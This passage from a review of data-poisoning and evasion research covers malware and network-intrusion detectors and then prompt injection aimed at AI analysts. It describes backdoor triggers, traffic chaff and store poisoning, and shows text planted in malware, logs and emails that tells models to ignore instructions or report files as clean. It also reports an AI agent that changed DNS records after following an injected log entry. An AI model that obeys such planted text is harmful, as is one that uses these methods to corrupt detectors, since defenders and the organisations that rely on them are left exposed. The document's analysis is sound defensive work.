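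They first tested whether they could reverse the verdicts of 13 antivirus engines, one engine at a time. Changing about nine bytes in every million made an engine miss 91% of malware on average. They also found changes that made ten of the 13 engines flag harmless files as malicious 86% of the time.

The poisoning test targeted 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that eight machine-learning detectors had all classified correctly. For each target, the researchers added between five and 100 altered files to a training set drawn from 241,070 Windows programs, then retrained the detectors. The table gives the share of the 60 unaltered targets that the retrained detectors misclassified, averaged over all eight.

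| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data, per target | Share of training data, all targets | Misjudged, labels from Microsoft Defender | Misjudged, labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 98% | 92% |

The paper's headline figure is that detectors misjudged 92.08% of targets with a poisoning share of 0.06% per target, but the poison for all 60 targets made up 3.7% of the training data. A separate test suggests that 0.06% can be enough for one target, though the sample was only two programs. The researchers poisoned the data against one program at a time, first the WannaCry ransomware and then a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 poisoned files, about 0.06% of the data, all eight detectors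 misjudged each program.

Routine testing would be unlikely to reveal the attack, because the detectors' average F1 score on ordinary files fell from 97.43% by at most 0.15 percentage points across the settings.

The evidence for hiding malware is weaker than the evidence for defamation, because the 13 engines are a simplified stand-in for VirusTotal. The researchers labelled a file harmless only if all 13 engines passed it, which made hiding malware harder but meant that one false detection was enough to defame a harmless program. When they submitted 30 altered files of each kind to the real VirusTotal, average detections of the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.9, well past the usual threshold of ten. Average detections of the malware fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so a typical training set would still have labelled most of it as malware. The researchers estimate that fooling all 70 or so engines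 would require very little change to a file, but they haven't shown this.

They also tried six defences. Five rank training files by how suspicious they look, and the researchers removed the top 5% of each class. The sixth trains several models on separate parts of the data, which can come with a mathematical guarantee. With labels from the 13 engines, the most effective defence reduced the misjudged share only from 92.08% to 82.14%. The five filters discarded more files than the attacker had planted, so a good ranking would have removed nearly all the planted files. But the filters looked for files that stood out, and the planted files resembled ordinary ones.

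Jieshuai Yang and colleagues suggest limiting how many near-identical files enter a training set, since all the poisoned files for one target are made from a single file. They didn't test this, but it suits the attack better than searching for unusual files. An attacker could make the copies more varied, but they might then no longer resemble the target closely enough to mislead the detector. The researchers also assume that planted files reach the training set. A company that scans files again after some weeks, or trusts its own collection over public uploads, might drop many of them.

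### The same files with correct labels

Wrong labels can make otherwise useful training data harmful to a detector. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five existing tools that automatically alter malware to get it past a detector. They added the altered files to the training data of a detector built on the EMBER design, varying the share of altered files in the data from 0.1% to 20% and how many of those files were labelled "harmless". This gave 99 detectors for each of two malware collections.

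On the first collection, a detector trained without altered files missed 26.1% of the altered malware in the test. When altered files made up 0.5% of the training data and were all mislabelled, it missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases. When the altered files were labelled correctly, the detector generally missed less altered malware than when it was trained without them. Adding altered files became harmful once a fifth of them were mislabelled.

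The rise to 92.8% was in how often the detector missed files altered by the same tools that had produced the poison, so it is little guide to how often the detector would miss ordinary malware. The detector had probably learned to treat the traces these tools leave as a sign of a harmless program. In effect the traces worked as a backdoor trigger, even though nobody had designed one. A criminal could benefit by running new malware through the same tools, but the poisoning would barely help malware without those traces evade detection.

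The first collection is also narrow, covering 17 malware families with many similar samples. A detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second, more varied collection. On the second collection, the detector missed 72.9% of the altered files before any poisoning, so an attacker had much less to gain. The altered files there still helped the detector when up to about a fifth of them were mislabelled.

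The figure of 92.8% also depends on the labelling service mislabelling every altered file, which a real service would be unlikely to do. Most of the leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček checked through VirusTotal resisted the alterations fairly well. This makes the worst case less likely, but the risk remains because lower error rates also did harm on the first collection.

### Lost detections or a higher threshold

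Dolejš and colleagues simulated a company that keeps retraining its detector on an incoming feed. They altered malware by adding to the list of system functions it imports and by adding extra sections, the blocks that make up a program file. They then put the altered files into the training data, labelled "harmless". When they labelled the files correctly, performance remained stable, although they don't give the figures.

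The rows below run from the lowest decision threshold to the highest.

| Alteration | Poison in training data | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 0.597 | 0.947 | 0.032 | 0.9922 |
| Sections, light | 5.81% | 0.674 | 0.934 | 0.021 | 0.9927 |
| Both, light | 5.24% | 0.678 | 0.935 | 0.021 | 0.9927 |
| Both, heavy | 6.73% | 0.700 | 0.931 | 0.020 | 0.9922 |
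| Both, medium | 6.68% | 0.701 | 0.930 | 0.019 | 0.9924 |
| Imports, light | 2.85% | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.009 | 0.9918 |

The researchers emphasise the last row, where the smallest amount of poison reduced recall from 0.947 to 0.860. The figures are consistent with a test set of 1,250 malicious and 1,250 harmless files, on which the poisoned detector would miss about 175 malicious files instead of 66.

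The poisoned detector would also wrongly flag only about 12 harmless files instead of 40. A detector that had lost its ability to recognise malware would not normally make fewer of these errors. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, hardly changed, so the poisoned detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before. The threshold, however, rose from 0.597 to 0.794. Recall and false positives fall together down nearly the whole table, as they would if only the threshold had changed. Much of the lost recall may therefore be due to calibration, meaning where the threshold sits on the scale of scores.

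The threshold could plausibly have risen if the researchers set it on data that included the poison. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.5%, and every mislabelled piece of malware with a high score would have counted as a false alarm, so they would have had to raise the threshold to stay at that rate. The paper doesn't say which data they used to set it. It also doesn't compare recall at equal false positive rates, which would show directly how much worse the detector had become.

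An operator who sets the threshold on contaminated data misses more malware whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If calibration is the main problem, the operator could probably recover most of the loss by setting the threshold on a small collection of files whose labels people have checked. If the detector had learned to confuse malware with harmless software, only better training data would help.

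The alterations may have contributed little to the worst result. The attacker has no access to the company's detector and tests files on a stand-in model. Judging by the reported figures, this model classified about 31% of the malware as harmless before any alteration. Light changes to the imports raised the share to only 32.6%. The most damaging poison therefore probably consisted mostly of mislabelled malware that the stand-in would have missed anyway. Dolejš and colleagues also attribute the damage to the wrong labels. Ordinary labelling mistakes on hard-to-detect malware might do similar harm without any attacker.

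All of these results come from a preliminary test with 12,500 files and one round of retraining. The experiment did not cover whether poisoned files would accumulate at a company that retrains every week, or whether a later scan would catch them.

### Filtering files before training

Dolejš and colleagues also built a filter to check files before they enter the training data. It consists of three models, which examine a file's byte values, its contents and its structure. The filter accepts a file only when all three agree on its label.

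The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files. The model that examines structure caught 94.2% by itself, while the other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%. But the heavily altered files had reduced recall only to 0.931, whereas the lightly altered files, for which the paper tabulates no filtering rate, had reduced it to 0.860. The filter may well stop some of the lightly altered files too, because the researchers judge from a chart of how often the three models agreed that changes to imports are easy to detect. Their conclusion that the filter stopped 95.6% of poisoning attempts is still too broad.

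The filter kept 84.5% of clean data, so it held back nearly one clean file in six. If 100 of 10,000 incoming files were poisoned, then even at the rate for heavily altered files, the filter would hold back about 96 poisoned files and about 1,530 clean ones, or 16 clean files for every poisoned one. People could review the held files, but automation was meant to avoid that work. Discarding them could make the detector worse over time, because the three models are most likely to disagree about unfamiliar files, and a detector needs those to keep up with new software.

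### Correct labels and a hidden trigger

Checking every label would stop the attacks in these three experiments, but not every poisoning attack. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor using correctly labelled files. The attacker adds the trigger pattern to harmless programs, which even a careful analyst will label as harmless, and the detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless software.

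Mingyue Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested this kind of attack against a system that combines an ordinary malware classifier with a drift detector, which identifies files unlike those the classifier learned from. Analysts inspect the 500 files that have drifted most and add them to the training data with correct labels, so an attacker has to get malware past the classifier and keep it out of those 500. In the Windows data, about 6,200 files arrived in the month the researchers tested.

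The attacker knew only a tenth of the original training data and could alter malware only in ways that kept it working. For the Windows files, this meant the attacker could change 17 of the classifier's 2,381 features.

The pattern alone often fooled the classifier, which limited how much poisoning could add. With the smallest changes allowed, 77.7% of altered Windows malware got past an unpoisoned classifier, compared with 85.5% after the researchers added 1,000 poisoned files to the training data. With the largest changes, both figures were 100%. The gain was bigger for Android apps with the smallest changes, where 4,000 poisoned files raised the rate from 72.1% to 87.8%. Poisoning seems to be useful mainly when an attacker can't alter the malware much.

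The drift detector complicated the attack. Large alterations fooled the classifier but could make a file so unusual that it was among the 500 selected for inspection. Adding more poisoned files also sometimes backfired. Some of the drift detectors use an autoencoder, a model that compresses each file's features into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from them. To reconstruct a growing number of poisoned files, a small autoencoder had to compress them to different values, and these did not all fit near the centre of the harmless group. It moved files with the trigger further out, where they looked suspicious. In one setting, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000.

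Defenders can't rely on this effect. With a larger autoencoder on the same Windows data, the distance was slightly smaller after 1,000 poisoned files than after 100. The outcome also depended on which stand-in model the attacker used to design the pattern, and the defender can't choose that model.

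## Network intrusion detectors that learn from traffic an attacker can shape

The malware detectors in the previous section learned from labelled files. Nobody can label every connection on a busy network, so many network detectors use anomaly detection instead. They learn what normal traffic looks like and flag traffic that differs greatly from it. They need no examples of attacks for training, and they can catch new kinds of attack.

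A detector that learns normal behaviour from unlabelled traffic assumes that the traffic is mostly harmless. Operators usually don't check this, because checking would require the labelling that the method avoids. They also keep retraining the detector on recent traffic, some of which an attacker may have sent. Traffic that raises no alarm becomes part of what the detector learns as normal, so the attacker can influence the training without changing any labels.

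### Extra traffic before a flood

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this kind of data poisoning in *Antidote* (2009), using traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. Nelson describes the experiments more fully in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). In the experiments, the attacker wants to overwhelm a victim with traffic sent across the network, without setting off the network's detector.

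Every five minutes the detector receives the volume of traffic on 54 links. Many of these volumes rise and fall together, for example between day and night. The detector uses a statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA) to find the patterns that account for the most variation. On Abilene, four patterns accounted for most of it. The detector subtracts the traffic these four patterns explain and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. A flood between two sites raises the volume on a particular set of links, and the four patterns normally don't explain that increase.

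For a week before the planned flood, the attacker sends junk traffic, or "chaff", along its route. The chaff makes the traffic volumes on those links vary strongly together. PCA identifies this kind of variation, so the retrained detector includes some of it in its normal patterns. When the flood comes, less of the traffic falls outside those patterns, and that remainder may stay below the detection threshold.

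The unpoisoned detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. It missed 28% after an attacker who could observe only one link added chaff when that link was already busy, raising average traffic on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38%, but nobody could have that knowledge in practice. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had reported 24% for the attacker who could observe only one link in an earlier version of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). They also found that giving the detector more than four patterns didn't protect it.

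An attacker can be less conspicuous by adding chaff gradually. In a second set of tests, the operator retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the old version had flagged. The attacker increased the chaff so that traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, and after three weeks the detector missed 50% of floods. Reaching the same miss rate in a single week required a traffic increase of about 18%. Removing flagged traffic barely helped, because at growth rates of 5% a week or less, the detector flagged only about 5% of the chaff.

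The weekly figures come from simulated traffic. Real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed badly even without poisoning. The single-week tests used the two weeks on which the detector worked best. These choices help isolate the effect of poisoning, but an operator would probably have started with a worse detector than the one in the experiments.

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more robust detector, Antidote. It estimates normal patterns with a version of PCA that gives extreme values less influence, and sets the alarm threshold from medians instead of averages. It performed almost as well as the original on clean traffic and missed roughly half as many floods after poisoning. When chaff grew by 2% a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the original missed more than 50%. When chaff grew faster, the attack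 became less effective after a few weeks, because Antidote flagged more and more of the chaff and excluded it from the next round of training.

The most sophisticated chaff, which the researchers had designed to defeat ordinary PCA, was the least effective kind against Antidote. An attacker who knew about Antidote might do better, and Nelson lists the worst possible attack on it as an open question.

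### How many points it takes to move the centre

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out the most that any attacker could achieve against a simpler detector. Experiments with particular kinds of chaff can't establish this limit. The detector represents each item of traffic as a point and accepts a new point if it lies within a radius *r* of the centre, which is the average of *n* past points. It updates the centre after each accepted point.

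Suppose an attacker plans an attack whose point lies two radii from the centre. The detector would flag the attack now, but would accept it if the centre moved one radius towards it. The attacker sends harmless points that the detector accepts, to pull the centre towards the planned attack. Each point works best on the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to the planned attack, because a point further out would raise an alarm and one further in would move the centre less.

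If the detector never forgets a point, each new one counts for less than the one before. The first planted point moves the centre by about *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by about *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. Let *D* be the total shift measured in radii. After *i* planted points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for *i* gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

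To shift the detector by one radius, the attacker needs about (*e* − 1)*n*, or 1.72*n*, points. If the detector has learned from 10,000 points, the attacker must add about 17,200. Each further radius multiplies the total number of points, old and planted together, by *e*, which soon makes long shifts impractical.

But a detector that never discards old points adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining it. Practical detectors keep a window of fixed size and drop an old point for each new one. Every planted point then moves the centre by *r*/*n*, however many came before, so the shift after *i* points, measured in radii, is *D* = *i*/*n*. Moving the centre one radius takes *n* planted points and moving it three radii takes 3*n*, compared with about 19*n* for a detector that keeps every point.

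Kloft and Laskov also considered a rule that drops the old point nearest to the new one. This keeps the stored points varied, but in their simulations the shift still grew in proportion to the number of planted points. When the data had many dimensions, the rule was less secure than the simple window.

So far the attacker has sent all the traffic. If genuine traffic keeps arriving, it pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the points that the detector learns from. On average each arrival moves the centre forward by ν/*n* radii because of the attacker and back by (1 − ν)*D*/*n* because of everyone else. The backward pull grows with the shift until the two balance, which gives

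expected D ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

This limit holds however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii. To move it by one radius, the attacker must supply half of the traffic. The table compares the three cases.

| Shift in radii | Points needed, nothing forgotten | Points needed, fixed window | Smallest share of traffic, with genuine traffic arriving |
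|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105n | 0.1n | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.65n | 0.5n | 33% |
| 1 | 1.72n | n | 50% |
| 2 | 6.39n | 2n | 67% |
| 3 | 19.1n | 3n | 75% |

The last column assumes that the detector accepts all genuine traffic. In fact, as the centre moves, some genuine points fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a saved version of the detector and pauses learning. The bound then becomes

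expected D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

If an attacker controls 5% of the traffic and false positives are limited to 1%, the largest expected shift rises only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii. The safeguard has little downside in theory, but the operator has to know the false positive rate, so someone must check alarms or keep trusted traffic for testing.

The bound on the attacker's share is the most useful of these results, but the protection it gives depends on the service. An attacker would struggle to supply half the requests to a popular website, but might easily supply half of those to a little-used server with its own detector. The bound also assumes that genuine traffic stays centred where it was at the start.

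Small shifts take few planted points in every column of the table, and a real attack may need only a small shift. Kloft and Laskov tested attacks from 20 classes against a detector trained on 250 genuine web requests, with the attacker in full control of the traffic. The number of planted requests was so small relative to the 250 that the two formulas for the number of points gave almost the same answer, so the exponential bound would have given little extra protection to a detector that never discarded old data. However, some planted requests had to be very long, which an operator might notice.

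These bounds don't carry over to the detector on Abilene, which learns how traffic varies as well as its average. They do explain why a slow attack is hard to tell from ordinary change, since each accepted point looks normal when it arrives. Software that watches for changes in traffic may not help much either. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested continuously learning detectors for networks of connected devices, with an alarm for drift (change in the data over time). The drift alarms never coincided with records whose labels the attacker had flipped. When the attacker added noise to the records instead, the overlap was small, and in one test one of 24 alarms fell on a poisoned record. This comparison is strict, because an alarm that responds to accumulated errors could come some time after the record that contributed to them.

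A fixed window eventually discards poisoned points, but some newer detectors keep old examples and reuse them at every update so that they can still detect rare attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that one corrupted example in that store can affect every later update.

### Backdoors from ten flows in a million

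Other network detectors learn from labelled examples. They usually work on flows, which are summaries of connections that record features such as duration, the number of packets and the time between them. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a neural network that sorts flows into harmless traffic and several types of attack. The trigger was a manipulated value in one or two of the roughly 80 recorded features.

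The paper's headline figure is that poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in every million, is enough for the attack to work. The table gives the results for brute-force attacks, in which someone tries many passwords in turn. "Success" is the share of attack flows with the trigger that the detector misclassified as the attacker wanted. The last column shows the result after a repair that removes parts of the detector's neural network.

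| Share of training data poisoned | Poisoned flows per million | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 500 | 100% | 1% |

Poisoning ten flows per million gave the attacker a 28% chance of success here, so the paper's description "highly effective" better fits 20 or 50 per million. Timing features worked well as triggers even with very low shares of poisoned flows. A single packet rate was a weak trigger, but two together came close to 100% success even at the lowest shares tested. With two-feature triggers, accuracy on ordinary flows stayed at about 97%.

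An attacker could easily send ten flows per million. Getting them into the training data with the right label is harder, and the difficulty depends on where the operator gets its labels. The test used recorded flows from a public dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so it doesn't show whether an outsider could do this on a live network.

Spelter and colleagues look for a backdoor by changing one feature at a time and finding the smallest change that makes the detector classify most attack flows as harmless. They try adding a fixed amount, setting a fixed value, and copying values from harmless flows. A feature that needs only a small change might be the trigger, but detectors without a backdoor are also very sensitive to some features. In one test, when features were ranked by how small a change they needed, the real trigger came only 21st.

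The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the suspect one, using a small dataset they trust to be clean. They run the same search on both networks and rank the features by how much the results differ. In two of the three cases the paper details, the real trigger ranked first. In the third, it ranked second, just behind a feature that nobody had poisoned. The ranking narrows the search a great deal, although the paper overstates the separation by calling it unambiguous.

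The ranking is more useful for locating a backdoor than for showing that one exists. It divides each difference by the largest one found, so some feature will score near the maximum even if the detector is clean. An operator with no other reason for suspicion would need to know how large the raw differences normally are.

Once operators have a likely trigger, they can delete the training flows that contain it and retrain. If they no longer have the training data, they can find the artificial neurons that respond most to the trigger, disable them, and train the network a little more on clean data. As the table shows, this second method nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five settings, but at 50 flows per million the backdoor still worked 26% of the time. The researchers note that this was the smallest share at which the original backdoor had always worked, but they don't explain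 why the repair failed there and succeeded at 100 flows per million. The difference could be due to chance in a single training run. Neither repair comes with a guarantee, unlike the certified defences in a later section.

### False records in a store of past traffic

Apurba and colleagues tested knowledge poisoning on the detector described at the start, in which a language model looks up similar past flows before it judges a new one. The store held 2,000 labelled records, divided equally among harmless traffic and nine types of attack. A small model, Mistral-7B, read the five records that best matched each new flow. The attacker copied attack records, relabelled the copies "harmless" and added them to the store. Because the copies were otherwise unchanged, the detector tended to retrieve them whenever a similar attack occurred.

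The defence moves suspicious records down the list of matches without deleting them. It penalises records that don't resemble the new flow closely enough, contain text that looks like an instruction, or have a label that doesn't fit. Only the label check is aimed at this attack. It finds the type of traffic that a record most resembles, and lowers the record's rank if it is labelled as a different type.

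The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the ten traffic types, which gives rare types as much weight as common ones. They tested on 499 flows, about 50 of each type, and averaged the results over three runs.

| False records added | Macro-F1, no defence | Macro-F1, with defence | Share of clean score kept, no defence | Share of clean score kept, with defence |
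|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 | 100% | 102% |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 98% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 90% | 89% |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 83% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 74% | 69% |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 62% | 57% |

Apurba and colleagues report that the defended system recovered all of an unpoisoned system's performance at 1% poisoning and 57% of it at 30%. The system with no defence kept 98% and 62%, so the defence made almost no difference at low rates and did slight harm at high ones. When the researchers switched the defence's parts on and off, the label check caused nearly all of the change in performance, which in those tests was for the worse. They suggest that pushing some records down the list also displaced useful ones.

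The defence also had the advantage of being calibrated on the store before the researchers added any false records. An operator who installed it later might have to calibrate it on a store that already contained some.

One or two false records had no measurable effect. Apurba and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single document often misled a system that looks things up, but the attacker had written that document for one particular question. Here the false records were ordinary copies, and at most one or two of the five records the model read could be false.

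Reading several records also helped against prompt injection. The researchers added text to a retrieved record telling the model to treat the flow as harmless, a technique that a later section covers for logs. The text changed the model's answer in 35–55% of cases, depending on the wording, when the model read only that record, but in 0.6–2.4% when it also read four clean records. The extra records produced this improvement, not the defence. The defence had nothing to reorder when there was only one record, and with five it lowered the score for three of the five kinds of injected text, in one case from 0.240 to 0.161. An attacker who could place text in several of the five records might succeed more often, but the researchers didn't test that.

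These figures can support only weak conclusions about real systems, because the detector was poor even without an attack. The language model scored 0.270 on the 499 flows with no attack and no defence, while XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.678 on the same flows. Random guessing among ten equally common types would score about 0.1, so the detector was not far above chance at 30% poisoning.

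The lookup seems to have been the main problem. In a separate test on 200 flows, the five retrieved records included at least one of the correct type only 19% of the time, compared with about 41% for five records picked at random from the store. The best match was of the correct type in 17.5% of cases, against 10% for a random pick, so the lookup found some useful information. But when the best match was of the wrong type, the other four records almost never included the correct one. With a better lookup, false records might reduce the system's performance more, since it would start higher, or the label check might have better information.

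The detector is also slow. It took about 1.9 seconds per flow on one graphics processor, nearly all of it spent running the language model. A network with a million flows a day would need about 22 such processors running continuously. Apurba and colleagues recommend putting the system behind a conventional detector, so that it examines and explains only the flows that the conventional detector selects. That would reduce the computation, but any attack that the conventional detector missed would never reach the language model.

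## Malware and log entries that address the AI analyst reading them

A comment in a malicious script or a few words in a web request can be enough to mislead a language model that examines the file or the traffic. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to training data or to a store of past records.

The model receives its operator's instructions and the suspicious file as a single sequence of text, as Cohen notes in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (2026). An operator can mark the boundary with labels, but an attacker can imitate them because they are also text.

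The attacker's words are part of the evidence, so removing them would not solve the problem. An analyst needs to know what messages and addresses a program contains, and an attack on a website often consists of the text in the request. The model has to read this text and work out its purpose without following any instructions in it.

Logs are an especially easy way to deliver such text because servers record hostile requests anyway, whereas an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or document has to wait for someone to retrieve it. Pandey and Bhujang point out that one request can carry both the attack and the words meant to hide it.

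An attacker's text can reach an AI agent through a log even when a firewall blocks the attack. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) describes a demonstration of this by the security company Tenet in August 2026. A firewall blocked a malicious web request and copied it into a log. An AI agent that later read the log followed the instruction in the request and changed the company's DNS records, which direct its web and email traffic. One coding agent did this in nine of ten attempts. Tenet also counted 48 organisations with the same exposed setup, though that doesn't mean anyone had attacked them.

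### Four attempts against malware scanners

A program named Skynet came to light in June 2025, when an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in it that tells a language model to drop its instructions and report that the file is clean. Check Point tested the code on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis without following the passage. The program looked half-finished, since it set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point could only guess why the author included the passage, and it names no product that the passage fooled.

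The second case was working malware. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported on eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular add-on for a tool that checks code for mistakes. When installed, it collected the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. It also contained a line of text, never used by the program, to assure the reader that the code was legitimate. Koi's scanner, which the company had trained to look for text aimed at AI tools, flagged the package because of that line. Koi doesn't know whether the line ever fooled a security product.

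The attacker may not have needed the prompt injection, because npm's inaction and outdated vulnerability databases better explain the package's survival. OpenSSF Package Analysis, an automated checking project, identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package online. The databases listed only that version, so developers who installed a later one got no warning. Downloads were approaching 17,000 by the time of Koi's report.

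In June 2026, a campaign named Hades tried to stop models from giving any verdict. Ferreira (2026) reported it on 12 June in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. The attackers had put malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. According to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the malicious JavaScript file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about forbidden subjects such as nuclear and biological weapons. Computers skip comments when running a program, but a scanner may still pass them to a language model, which might then refuse to continue. The campaign also used the older approach. ESET's *GuardBreaker* reports that the security company StepSecurity found instructions for models to disregard the malicious code and report the package as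 clean.

Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, tested a file with similar bait from Shai-Hulud, a related wave of malware. Claude refused to analyse it in every setup, including the chatbot, the programming interface (API) and a coding agent. Gemini's chatbot detected the malware, but a safety filter blocked Gemini's answer over the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running locally read the file to the end and identified both the planted text and the malicious code.

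Cohen attributes the difference to guardrails, which are separate safety filters on a model's input and output. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code when the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The bait worked on some widely used models, but the test covered one file and companies change their filters often, so the results for particular models may not last. A scanner that treats a refusal as "nothing found" would let the file through, but Cohen doesn't name one that did.

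Simpler checks were enough to catch this file. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code and don't need to run anything, yet it started a program during installation. That program unpacked and ran a large block of disguised code.

The same trick soon appeared in an attack on a target in Ukraine. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported on 31 August that ESET had found it in a script belonging to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. A comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The script downloaded MATCHBOIL, a program the group uses to install further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and published a longer account on 10 September.

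ESET's researchers found the comment in the script. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had already documented the chain of infection in July. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The group's recent malware had also checked for conventional analysis tools. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports name no model or product that the comment defeated.

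### How common and how successful

The broadest review comes from Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Talos went looking for this kind of text, so the samples don't show how often defenders meet it. The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, predates Skynet. It opens with a comment, addressed to language models, that describes the script as harmless arithmetic needing no analysis. Over the next 15 months Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Copying the comment takes the attacker no effort, but defenders could find all ten scripts by searching for one sentence.

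Other attempts took more work. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites a SentinelLABS report on macOS.Gaslight, malware that contained 3.5 kilobytes of fabricated system messages. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), a Talos newsletter, mentions text designed to mislead particular models. One of the four families, MANTLEMAZE, also uses vulnerable drivers to disable security software, according to the newsletter, so its developers evidently didn't rely on misleading text alone.

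In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cadieux gives 35% as the success rate for the techniques in general, but Fetterman's wording limits it to the best ones, so a typical attempt probably succeeded less often. Even so, a scanner that passed one malicious file in three would not be reliable enough to use as the only defence.

Attackers have also started putting such text in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises research that the email security company Barracuda published on 7 October. One message targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence with a password-protected attachment, which many mail scanners can't open. Hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate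 or urgent in its inbox summary. In another example, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to add a false priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. An accounts clerk who trusted the summary might then pay the attacker without opening any attachment. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

### Forty-eight tests with log entries

These incidents show what attackers try, but they provide little evidence of which wording works or which defence helps. Pandey and Bhujang compared wordings and defences in a controlled experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated logs of common attacks, such as attempts to run database commands through a web form, and added a short text to one field that an attacker could control.

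The attacks used four kinds of text. One was a plain command to ignore earlier instructions. Another falsely claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator. A third imitated the structure around the log, so that the entry appeared to end and a verdict to follow. The last was a command disguised as encoded data.

The model's task was to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log harmless, wrote a summary that left out or played down the malicious activity, or advised against acting.

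The researchers combined the four texts and three tasks with four levels of defence. The first level had no defence, and the second put each field inside labels and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious keywords. The fourth kept the labels, dropped the filter and restricted the model's output to fixed answers. That made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs.

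The plain command never worked in classification and succeeded in at most 15% of cases in the other tasks. The imitation of encoded data didn't work in any task. The table gives the success rates of the other two.

| Task | Text | No defence | Labels | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
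| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The undefended classifier missed 68% of malicious logs (about 82 of 120) when they contained a false claim of authority. It missed none of the logs that contained a plain command, so the false claim must have caused nearly all of these errors.

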